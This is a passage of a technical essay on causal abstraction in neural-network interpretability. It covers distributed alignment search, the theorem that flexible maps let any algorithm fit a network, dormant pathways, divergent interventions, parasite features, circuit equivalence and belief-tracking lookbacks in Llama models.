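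The hand-built network for hierarchical equality violates the second assumption. Its hidden activations are all 0 for both (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), so no map, however complicated, can recover the first object from them. Once a network has discarded information, later layers can't implement an algorithm that needs it. The trained equality network seems to discard much less. In a sample of 1.28 million random inputs, no two had the same activations.

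The proof also treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer has.

### How the proof works

For example, hierarchical equality has 16 four-bit inputs, which can be numbered from 1 to 16. If a layer has two neurons that produce a different pair of activations for each input, the activations identify the input. A map can then recode them as two numbers, u and v, that both equal the input's number. With v left spare, u can represent any variable in the algorithm, because the input's number determines the variable's value.

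If a swap takes u from source number m and leaves v at base number n, the layer holds the pair (m, n). No normal run produces this pair unless m and n are equal, so normal runs don't constrain how the map translates it back into activations for the rest of the network. The map can therefore translate the pair into activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Slightly different activations lead to the same answer, so there are enough for each pair to have its own, which keeps the map invertible.

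Suppose the base is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the source is (0, 0, 1, 1). One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches and then does the rest in a single step. It takes "matches" from the source, finds that the base's second pair differs, and answers no. Another algorithm copies the first object and computes the answer from there. It takes 0 from the source and combines it with the rest of the base to get (0, 1, 1, 0), in which both pairs differ, so it answers yes. The first algorithm's map translates (m, n) into activations that produce a no, and the second's translates (m, n) into activations that produce a yes. Filling in both maps this way for all 16 × 15 = 240 pairs gives each algorithm an IIA of 100% on the same network.

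Such a map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to output the yes or no that the map specifies. The full proof builds a map like this for each layer in turn and uses the spare neurons to carry the values of earlier variables forward.

### What trained maps can do

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it or that it will work on new inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tests both by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can compute a complicated function and then undo it exactly.

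With a rotation, the trained equality network gave the familiar result that the two comparisons were easy to find in the first layer and much harder to find in the third. With the reversible network, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer showed where the comparisons take place. This more powerful map also reached an IIA of more than 80% on an equality network with random weights.

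The experiments on language models used Pythia, a family of open models available in many sizes and at many stages of training. Each prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first, to output the other name. Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with random weights, models of all four sizes reached an IIA close to 100% under the non-linear map. Under rotations, only the fully trained 410-million-parameter model came near that, and its IIA rose during training at about the same time as its accuracy.

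An untrained network can't do the task, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so its high IIA needs another explanation. The map can affect the answer only when something is swapped. Otherwise, translating the activations and then translating them back leaves them unchanged, and the network gives its usual answer, which is often wrong. An algorithm that always gives the right answer therefore can't be an exact abstraction of that network, whatever the IIA. The tests on the equality network always replaced at least one variable with its value on a separately drawn input, so this mismatch never lowered the score. Including cases where the base is its own source would have lowered it. Those cases measure ordinary accuracy, which the paper reports separately.

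In the main experiments on names, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. In another check, the test sentences used only new names, and the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still reached 100%, and a rotation did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had probably learned facts about particular names. This comparison covers only one model size and one task, but it distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which IIA on familiar names did not.

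Even a powerful map didn't fit every algorithm. On the trained equality network, IIA for the algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. A map trained on 1,000 examples reached over 99% on those same examples, but one trained on 1.28 million couldn't get above 55% even on its training examples, so it was probably too small to store the table that the proof describes. The network had also moved inputs with the same answer very close together. In its third layer, the smallest distance between two inputs with different answers was about 270 times the smallest distance between two with the same answer, compared with two times for the raw inputs. A map for the first object would have to detect minute differences that the network hardly uses.

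### Rocks that compute

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty with physical objects. Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) famously objected to accounts of computation that require only a mapping between physical states and program states. For example, we could map the state of a rock warming in the sun at noon to the first state of some program, its state a minute later to the second, and so on. Under this mapping, the rock has run the program. Arguments like this are called triviality arguments because they make it almost trivial to claim that something computes.

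The mapping succeeds because it treats each state as a single label and covers only what happened that afternoon. It fails David Chalmers's stricter test, which requires that separate parts of the rock would affect one another as the program's variables do, including in situations that never arose.

In a later version of *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because it seems to get past Chalmers's test. The recoded layer does have separate parts, and swapping one of them has the effect the algorithm predicts. But those parts are coordinates chosen by whoever designed the map, and they need not match anything that functions as a unit in the network.

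The theorem is also narrower than the old arguments in one respect. It applies only to systems that already solve the task, so it doesn't imply that rocks are computers. But it does trivialize the choice between algorithms that give the same answers, which is the choice interpretability researchers want to make.

### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues also provide a good test case for possible replies, the circuit that solves hierarchical equality without comparing the second pair on its own. Call the two-step algorithm M and this circuit M*. Where M stores B1 and B2, M* stores

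D1 = eq(A1, A2)
D2 = 1 if the answer to the whole task is yes, otherwise 0

A single rule computes D2 from all four bits. The output C copies D2, and D1 has no effect on it.

The map used to find M inside M* is B1 = D1 and B2 = eq(D1, D2). Its inverse is D1 = B1 and D2 = eq(B1, B2).

On the earlier base (1, 1, 1, 0), D1 = 1 and D2 = 0. On the earlier source (0, 1, 0, 0), both are 0. Copying D1 from the source leaves the answer at no, because nothing depends on D1. The new variables are B1 = 1 and B2 = 0 on the base, and B1 = 0 and B2 = 1 on the source. Copying B1 from the source gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 0, which translates back to D1 = 0 and D2 = eq(0, 0) = 1. The answer becomes yes, as it does in the two-step algorithm.

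Every other swap also agrees, so M has an IIA of 100% on M*. But the translation back performed the last step of M, the comparison of B1 with B2, and the circuit only copied the result afterwards.

#### Linear maps only

Restricting maps to rotations rules out this match. B2 is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal, and no straight line separates the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0). In general, a rotation can compute much less of an algorithm than a reversible neural network can.

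The restriction also excludes some cases that look genuine. A neuron that stores the digits 3 and 7 as 3.7 holds both, and a later layer might well use them separately, but a rotation can't swap one without the other. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. This is some evidence that such cases are rare, but most of the searches they list assumed linear maps from the start.

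Nor does linearity remove every false match. Rotations fitted algorithms to very wide untrained networks in the original DAS experiments. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, some rotations scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which the paper takes as a sign that they may learn part of the task. (A swap can also repair a network's mistake, as in the price comparison in Alpaca, so a score like this is ambiguous.)

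#### A price for complexity

A less rigid rule would allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes and never settled on one method. Some compared a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random labels, some plotted accuracy against complexity, and others measured how many bits it takes to describe the probe and the labels together. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is named after this problem, since it finds no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity.

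M* shows why it is hard to set a general limit on how complex a map can be. Its map needs only one comparison in each direction, and a limit that allowed rounding a number to separate two digits would probably allow that comparison too. It may be better to ask whether the map performs a step that the algorithm assigns to the network. Rounding passes this test because separating 3 from 0.7 is not part of adding or comparing digits. The map for M* is simple but fails, because comparing B1 with B2 is the final step of M.

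#### Success on new inputs

Requiring a map to work on new inputs is a good way to exclude lookup tables, as the test with new names showed. It doesn't exclude M*, because the map for M* is correct for all 16 inputs, and someone who worked it out from a few of them would be right about the rest.

Geiger and colleagues have a broader kind of generalisation in mind. They imagine a child who succeeds at the task with pairs of shapes and faces and then sees a pair of arrows. If she uses the two-step algorithm, she only has to judge whether the arrows match, and everything else works as before. They think we usually want an explanation to predict such cases, including what a system will do after further training.

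M and M* could differ here, depending on how they receive the arrows. If an earlier process turns "up" and "down" into bits for A3 and A4, both give the right answer. If the system instead gains a separate detector for matching arrows, M can use the detector's result as B2, but M* has no variable that could receive it. This test can therefore distinguish the two, but it requires watching a system learn, which may not be possible with a single trained network.

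#### Control as enough

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count all invertible maps, at least for a minimal notion of implementation, because such a map gives a researcher full control. For any question of the form "what if this variable had been different?", the researcher can use the map to find the matching change to the network, and changing one variable leaves the others alone. On this view M* does implement M, though it may still be a poor explanation, because a good explanation requires more than implementation. They compare the theorem to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's (1970) result that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People usually welcome that result as a discovery about what successful behaviour requires.

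They also note that the maps in the theorem look contrived, and cite the failure of reversible networks to learn them. But the reversible networks failed only on the algorithm that copies the first object, and learned the maps for the other two algorithms on the equality network almost perfectly.

The problem with this reply is that control is easy to achieve when the map supplies the answers. Anyone can make a network output "yes" by overwriting its last layer. To set B1 in M*, the researcher computes eq(B1, B2) and writes the result into D2, so the control depends on a computation done outside the circuit. If we call this implementation, then "the network implements M" no longer explains how the network gets its answers.

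The later version of the paper partly allows for this by defining implementation relative to a chosen class of maps. It predicts that the right class will vary with the kind of system and task. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the allowed maps.

### When two explanations count as one

The number of algorithms that fit a network also depends on when two explanations count as different. Researchers often infer that circuits with different connections use different mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested that inference on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. After reading "A B C D", some other text, and then "A B C", the model has to predict D.

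They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed sample, and ran an automatic circuit search three times on each. With five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits. Circuits found with rare tokens were larger than those found with common ones and had different connections, but connections found with one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that activations from different bands could replace one another. Repeating the search on the same band also produced different circuits, so the search seems to pick one of many interchangeable sets of connections rather than a special mechanism for rare words.

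A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. The tests detected that difference, but they didn't cover specialisation at particular token positions or inside components, so finer differences between rare and common words remain possible. Still, the 85 circuits in the XOR network may not all be different mechanisms.

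*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two algorithms, or interpretations, as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Its test for equivalence doesn't require knowing either algorithm. The researcher makes variants of two models by altering components that play no part in the task, then checks whether each model is more similar to its own variant than to the other model. Similarity is how well a linear function can convert one model's activations into the other's. The score is close to 1 if a model is as likely to resemble the other model as its own variant, and 0 if it always resembles its own variant more.

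Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 transformers for each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

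They then tested the task of predicting who receives a gift. The average was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models of all sizes. If the method is reliable, a researcher could study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the result to the one with 2.8 billion. The method needs a circuit to start from, because the researcher has to know which components can be altered safely.

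Measuring how alike two algorithms are again requires deciding which maps to allow. No linear function turns D1 and D2 into B1 and B2, so if only linear maps are allowed, M* and M count as different algorithms when those two pairs of values are compared. If any invertible map is allowed, each pair can be translated into the other without loss.

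## Interventions that give the right answer for the wrong reason

An alignment map that only rotates activations can compute little of an algorithm itself, but swapping activations with it can still produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. In that case, the swap shows that a researcher can control the output by changing activations along a certain direction, but not that the network itself uses that direction.

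### Dormant pathways

A very small example is a network that copies its input, a number x, to its output y through three hidden neurons:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
y = 2h2 + h3

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call h1 causally disconnected because no value of h1 can change the output. They call h2 dormant because it is 0 on every input, so swapping it between inputs does nothing, but setting it to any nonzero value would change the output. Only h3 carries x to the output.

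Take 1 as the base and 5 as the source. Swapping the network's copy of x should raise the output from 1 to 5.

| Taken from the source | h1, h2, h3 after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Position along the diagonal between h1 and h2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last row is the misleading one. The source lies further along the diagonal than the base only because its h1 is larger, but moving the base along the diagonal raises both h1 and h2 by 2, and h2 affects the output. The swap therefore takes its information from h1, which has no effect on the output, and changes the output through h2, which carries no information. It works for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100%.

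DAS searches for a direction that produces the desired output, so it can find a diagonal like this. Makelov and colleagues expect this mainly in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately. In the smallest GPT-2, the MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix then compresses their activations to 768 numbers. The matrix's null space, the set of directions that it turns into zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. Activations can vary along these directions with almost any property of the input without affecting the output.

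Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in GPT-2 with the earlier sentences about Mary and John, in which "John" appears twice and the right answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The source sentence had the two names in the opposite order, so a successful swap should make GPT-2 answer "John".

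GPT-2 normally gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John". The table shows how much of that gap each swap removed, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 100% the two names are equally probable on average, and above 100% "John" is more probable.

| What is swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
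| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference for that answer. The copying network shows the same pattern, since swapping h1 and h2 together has no effect. Removing the null-space part of the MLP direction also eliminated most of its effect, whereas the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction genuine, so they object to trusting the swap alone, not to DAS itself.

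Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with facts. Some methods edit a fact, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in, by making a small change to one weight matrix. Other researchers had noticed that these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit may work by activating a dormant pathway.

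### The reply, and what still divides the two sides

Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied within months. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent things.

Wu and colleagues argue that the null-space test also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, the direction of h3 is (0, 0, 1). Part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), lies in the null space of the output weights, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. When they swap along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject h3, even though everyone agrees it is the one neuron that does the copying.

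This calculation is flawed because a swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it gives the activations (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h3 passes. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the result worse.) The misleading diagonal also passes. Because the network has a single output, removing the null-space part of any direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1), so the test can't distinguish h3 from the diagonal. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable in this network, though not for the reason they give. In GPT-2 the matrix preserves 768 directions instead of one, so the test can be more informative.

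Their more general point concerns coordinates. Let a = h1 + h2 and b = h1 − h2. The output is then

y = a − b + h3,

and on ordinary inputs all three terms equal x, so the network computes x − x + x. Swapping along the diagonal replaces a, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In these coordinates, a is a perfectly good copy of the input, and linear algebra gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to the other. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the copying network. They reply that in a transformer, the equivalent change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components. Nearly every MLP between two components that exchange a signal would also have to contain its own pair of cancelling copies, which they find implausible.

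Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The swaps in MLP layers changed at most 4.2% of answers, compared with an IIA of around 85% in the price-comparison experiment on Alpaca, so they would count the search as a failure. Makelov and colleagues prefer the other measure because several components usually share a signal. If swapping each of three components removed half of the preference, swapping all three would reverse the answer. Both points are reasonable, but a researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected this MLP direction.

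The two sides agree about what each swap does but disagree about whether it is evidence of what happens without a swap. On ordinary inputs a and b always cancel, so an explanation of how the network copies x can leave both out, and an explanation that relies on a alone is misleading. But causal abstraction only requires the network and the algorithm to respond alike to matching interventions, and the diagonal meets that requirement. Geiger later became a co-author of the version of Makelov, Lange and Nanda's paper published in 2024.

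### Activations the network never produces

The diagonal swap sets h2 to 2, although h2 is 0 on every input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions push a network into states it never reaches by itself, and when this matters.

It is hard to swap neuron values between inputs without creating combinations that never occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that if natural activations fill a convex region, some swap of individual neurons will leave it, unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

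Grant and colleagues measure this divergence in language models with the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into another. They compare the distance between altered and natural activations with a baseline distance between two sets of natural activations, one of which comes from inputs on which the variables really have the values that the intervention was meant to produce. Divergence exceeded the baseline for DAS on the price-comparison task, for sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and for a simpler method that adds the average difference between two groups of activations. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that results from these methods are wrong.

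Some divergence is harmless. A change in the null space of all later computation can't affect the output. If the network uses only a variable's sign, swapping 7 for 2 is also harmless, even in a context where 2 never occurs. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being made. A change that leaves a whole layer's output intact may still invalidate a claim about one weight inside that layer.

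Divergence is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural inputs. They construct a network with four activations, h1 to h4, that feed three neurons:

u1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)
u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The answer is A if u1 + u2 + u3 is above 0, and B otherwise. The intervention adds the average difference between the A and B activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B activation.

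| Case | h1, h2, h3, h4 | u1, u2, u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second natural A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First natural B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second natural B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B after the intervention | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the intervention | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

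Both answers change to A, as a researcher would hope, but the first changes only because of u3. Since u3 is 0 on every natural input, this change is no evidence of how the network normally recognises an A.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a number that represents context. After the intervention on the first B, the network answers A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above, although no natural input gives C at any value below 1. A test that used only values below 0.75 would miss this effect.

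Their remedy is to add a term to the DAS loss that penalises the distance between each swapped activation vector and the average of natural activations on which the variables have the intended values. On the price-comparison task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the IIA. The researchers then tested a version that considers only the directions DAS has found, using artificial data with ten classes. Divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99% with either loss. Maps trained with this penalty also transferred better to classes they hadn't been trained on. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on new classes.

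The remedy has limits, most of which Grant and colleagues state. It reduces harmless as well as harmful divergence, it makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and the evidence that it improves transfer comes only from small artificial tasks. The target can also be unnatural. In the network above, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which makes u1, u2 and u3 all 0, so the network outputs B. Pulling swapped activations towards that average would therefore move them towards the wrong answer.

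### Parasite features

A swap can also mislead when it uses only directions that are active in ordinary runs. For example, English verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are") but not in gender. Yet *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports directions in language models through which swapping "man" for "woman" makes a plural verb more likely.

Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature in terms of two directions in a layer. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, here the subject's gender. A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way, here from a singular verb to a plural one. If the network uses the two independently, and an alignment map joins them so that the property appears to control the output, the result is a parasite feature. They admit that they have no general definition of "independently",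 but they offer two conditions, either of which should normally be enough: the property and the output are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect what the other does.

For a single swapped coordinate, any invertible linear map changes the base activations as follows:

new = base + [r · (source − base)] w

Here r is the direction that the map reads, and w is the direction that it writes. The product r · w must equal 1, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and one for number, where a value above 0 produces a plural verb. Both subjects are singular, with a number coordinate of −1. Let the map read gender, r = (1, 0), and write to both coordinates, w = (1, 1). With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the gender coordinates differ by 2, and

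new = (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1).

The number coordinate is now 1, so the verb becomes plural. In the opposite direction, the result is (−1, −3) and the verb stays singular.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under three conditions:

- There is a steering direction. Activations beyond a threshold T on one side give one output, and those beyond T on the other side give the other.
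- There is a discriminative direction. The two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of zero, each at a distance of more than D.
- The groups are compact enough. Let G be the smallest distance between any activation and the steering threshold, S the largest spread within a group along the discriminative direction, and M the largest natural value along the steering direction. Then G/S must be greater than (M + T)/2D.

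The last condition ensures that the map can write strongly enough to move every activation across the threshold when the groups differ, but not so strongly that differences within a group also move activations across it. The two directions must also not be parallel, but the network need not connect them.

Sutter and colleagues leave out a condition that the theorem needs. As with the untrained networks, an algorithm can be an exact abstraction only if the network already follows it when nothing is swapped. The gender algorithm fails this condition because "woman" normally gets a singular verb. In their experiment, the researchers trained the map to leave the output unchanged when the genders match, which avoids the problem. A simple test of behaviour would therefore expose the gender algorithm, but not a parasite feature for a task that the model does correctly.

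#### How rotations compare

A rotation preserves lengths, so r and w must be the same direction. In the example, the best choice is the diagonal between gender and number. It changes the number coordinate by only 1, from −1 to 0, which is not quite enough for a plural. If "man" and "woman" were at −3 and 3, the same rotation would take the number coordinate to 2. So rotations can also find parasite features, but the groups have to be further apart. Sutter and colleagues prove this in a second theorem, which requires D to be greater than M + T.

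The experiments compared rotations with maps that are only slightly more flexible, which rotate the layer and then stretch the first two coordinates. One coordinate was swapped at the subject's last token, and each map was trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others. In the Pythia model with one billion parameters, rotations had some effect and the maps that also stretch had a stronger one. The table gives the best layer for two other models. The scores are natural logarithms, so 2.83 means the swap changed the odds between the two verb forms by a factor of 17.

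| Model | Rotation | Rotation and stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.03 (factor of 8) | 2.83 (factor of 17) |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.53 (factor of 13) | 2.46 (factor of 12) |

In GPT-2 medium, a rotation changed the odds by a factor of 13, although this doesn't mean that the plural became the more likely verb. Restricting DAS to rotations therefore doesn't rule out such large changes. The stretched maps include all rotations, so their lower score in this model must be a failure of training. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether rotations find parasite features in this model.

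The gender example does little harm, because nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. Addition is more troubling, because carrying a one is a plausible step. Rotations had failed to isolate a carry variable in Llama 3.1, which adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. With the extra stretch, swapping a single coordinate in layer 20 raised or lowered the answer by 10, as the algorithm predicts. To see why, Sutter and colleagues set the two stretched coordinates to many values and recorded the answers. Prompts with and without a carry were clearly separated along one diagonal, but all lay in a central region where the answer didn't change. The answer changed only along the other diagonal. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

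They conclude that the carry feature is a parasite, though Llama may still store a carry non-linearly.

### Checks and the errors they catch

The three errors overlap. A dormant direction that starts to vary is a divergence by definition, and Sutter and colleagues treat dormant pathways as a special case of parasite features. But no single check detects all three errors. Some of the conclusions below come from experiments, and others follow from the worked examples.

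| Check | Dormant pathway | Harmful divergence | Parasite feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare swapped activations with natural ones | Usually | Detects divergence, but not whether it does harm | Can miss it |
| Swap or delete a larger part of the layer | Yes | Not reliably | Often |
| Test on held-out inputs | Not reliably | Sometimes | Not reliably |
| Repeat on an untrained network | Not reliably | Not reliably | Unlikely |
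| Try to control an unrelated variable | Probably | Sometimes | Yes |

Comparing swapped activations with natural ones is the obvious check for divergence, but it can miss a parasite feature. In the grammar example, the swap produced the activations (1, 1), which the word "women" would also produce. The comparison must use only activations from inputs on which every variable has its intended value, which here means inputs with a singular subject. To test for harmful divergence, Grant and colleagues suggest adding the unnatural part of a swapped activation to many natural ones and checking whether any outputs change.

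Swapping more of the layer is a valid test if the source and base differ only in the variable of interest. A genuine effect should then survive, but the MLP direction's effect vanished when the whole MLP activation was swapped. Copying both coordinates from "woman" to "man" likewise gives (1, −1) and a singular verb. Deletion is a similar test, provided it covers the whole plane. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional plane that contained the carry feature, Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so Llama hardly needs that plane, although other parts of the model might have compensated. In the copying network, deleting only the diagonal changes the output to 0, which makes the diagonal look essential, but deleting h1 and h2 together changes nothing.

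Testing on held-out inputs exposes maps that have memorised their training examples, and testing in new contexts can reveal a hidden pathway. But the diagonal in the copying network works for every number, so held-out numbers would not expose it. Parasite features also passed a test on new words. In sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", Sutter and colleagues made the topic, entertainment or food, control whether Llama judged the sentiment to be positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives not used to train the map, the swap changed the odds by a factor of 37.

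Running the same search on an untrained network is a good way to check whether the search is too flexible, as the experiments on Alpaca and Pythia with random weights showed. But it does little to rule out parasite features, because these depend on directions for gender, number or arithmetic that a network has to learn. A search could fail on the untrained network and still find a parasite feature in the trained one.

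The most direct check for a parasite is to train the same map to produce an effect that makes no sense for the task. Sutter and colleagues kept the difference between prompts with and without a carry, but trained the map to change Llama's answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. No algorithm for addition uses a carry this way. The swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number, so success with 10 is no evidence that Llama carries a one.

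## Causal models found inside language models

The carry feature in Llama failed its checks, but other algorithms have held up better. In the most convincing cases, the hypothesis predicts a surprising result, such as an answer that is wrong for both the base and the source, and the swap produces it. The models in these studies range from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a Llama model with 405 billion, and all of them answer without first writing out their reasoning. Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and these experiments don't cover the part of the computation that passes through that text.

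### Tracking beliefs in a story

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses short stories in which two characters each do something to an object. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt includes a question about what one character believes a container holds. The right answer is "unknown" if that character neither filled the container nor saw it filled.

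Only three of the 15 models tested got more than 80% of the questions right both with and without a sentence about who could see whom. The most detailed experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the main ones were repeated on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model answers correctly.

Their hypothesis is that the model keeps track of the order in which things appear:

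1. Give each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At each drink, store the IDs of the character and object that belong with it. The token "coffee" then holds "second character, second object" alongside its own ID, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copy their IDs to the last token of the prompt.
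4. Find the drink whose stored character and object match, and retrieve its ID, "second drink".
5. Use this ID to find the word itself, and output "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks. In a lookback, the model holds two copies of the same information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is the information the model will need. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. An attention head computes a query from the later token and a key from each earlier one, and it copies information mostly from the token whose key best matches the query. Because the pointer shapes the query and the address shapes the key, the head finds the right token and copies the payload to the later one. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn lookbacks because the story comes before the question, so they have to store facts in a form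 that works for many possible questions.

The most informative swap tests step 5. In the base story above, the question is about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee". In the source story, Carla comes first and the drinks are new, so the answer is the first drink, "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the last token from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time. Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The hypothesis predicts this answer, because at that stage the vector should hold only "first drink", and the first drink in the base story is beer. Beyond layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, but this is weak evidence, since a late vector would carry the source's answer under almost any hypothesis.

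Other swaps test the earlier steps.

| Vectors copied into the base run | Layers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | 20–34 | The other drink in the base story |
| Drinks, from a story with the same facts in reverse order | 33–38 | The other drink in the base story |
| Last token | 34–52 | The base story's drink in the position of the source's answer |
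| Last token | After 56 | The source's answer |

In the second row, the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" each replace a vector for the same word. The two stories contain the same words and facts in a different order, yet the answer flips. The intervention in the first row works only if the drinks' vectors stay fixed. If the model recomputes them, the pointer and the address both change and still match, so the model should still give its original answer. Prakash and colleagues ran that version too, and the answer didn't reliably flip. Both results are hard to explain unless the model copies the order information to two places.

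Some stories include a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which means Bob should also know what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for these stories, in which later tokens use an ID for the visibility sentence to fetch information about the observed character. To test this, they copied activations from a story where one character can observe the other into a story where the character can't. Copying the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to a drink in layers 10 to 23, and copying those at the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when they copied both, which they interpret as evidence that a pointer and an address have to match. But the same gap would appear if the information moved to the later tokens in several stages, because copying either set of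 activations alone would then transfer only part of it. They suspect that this lookback retrieves the observed character's ordering ID, but they couldn't confirm this using stories with two characters.

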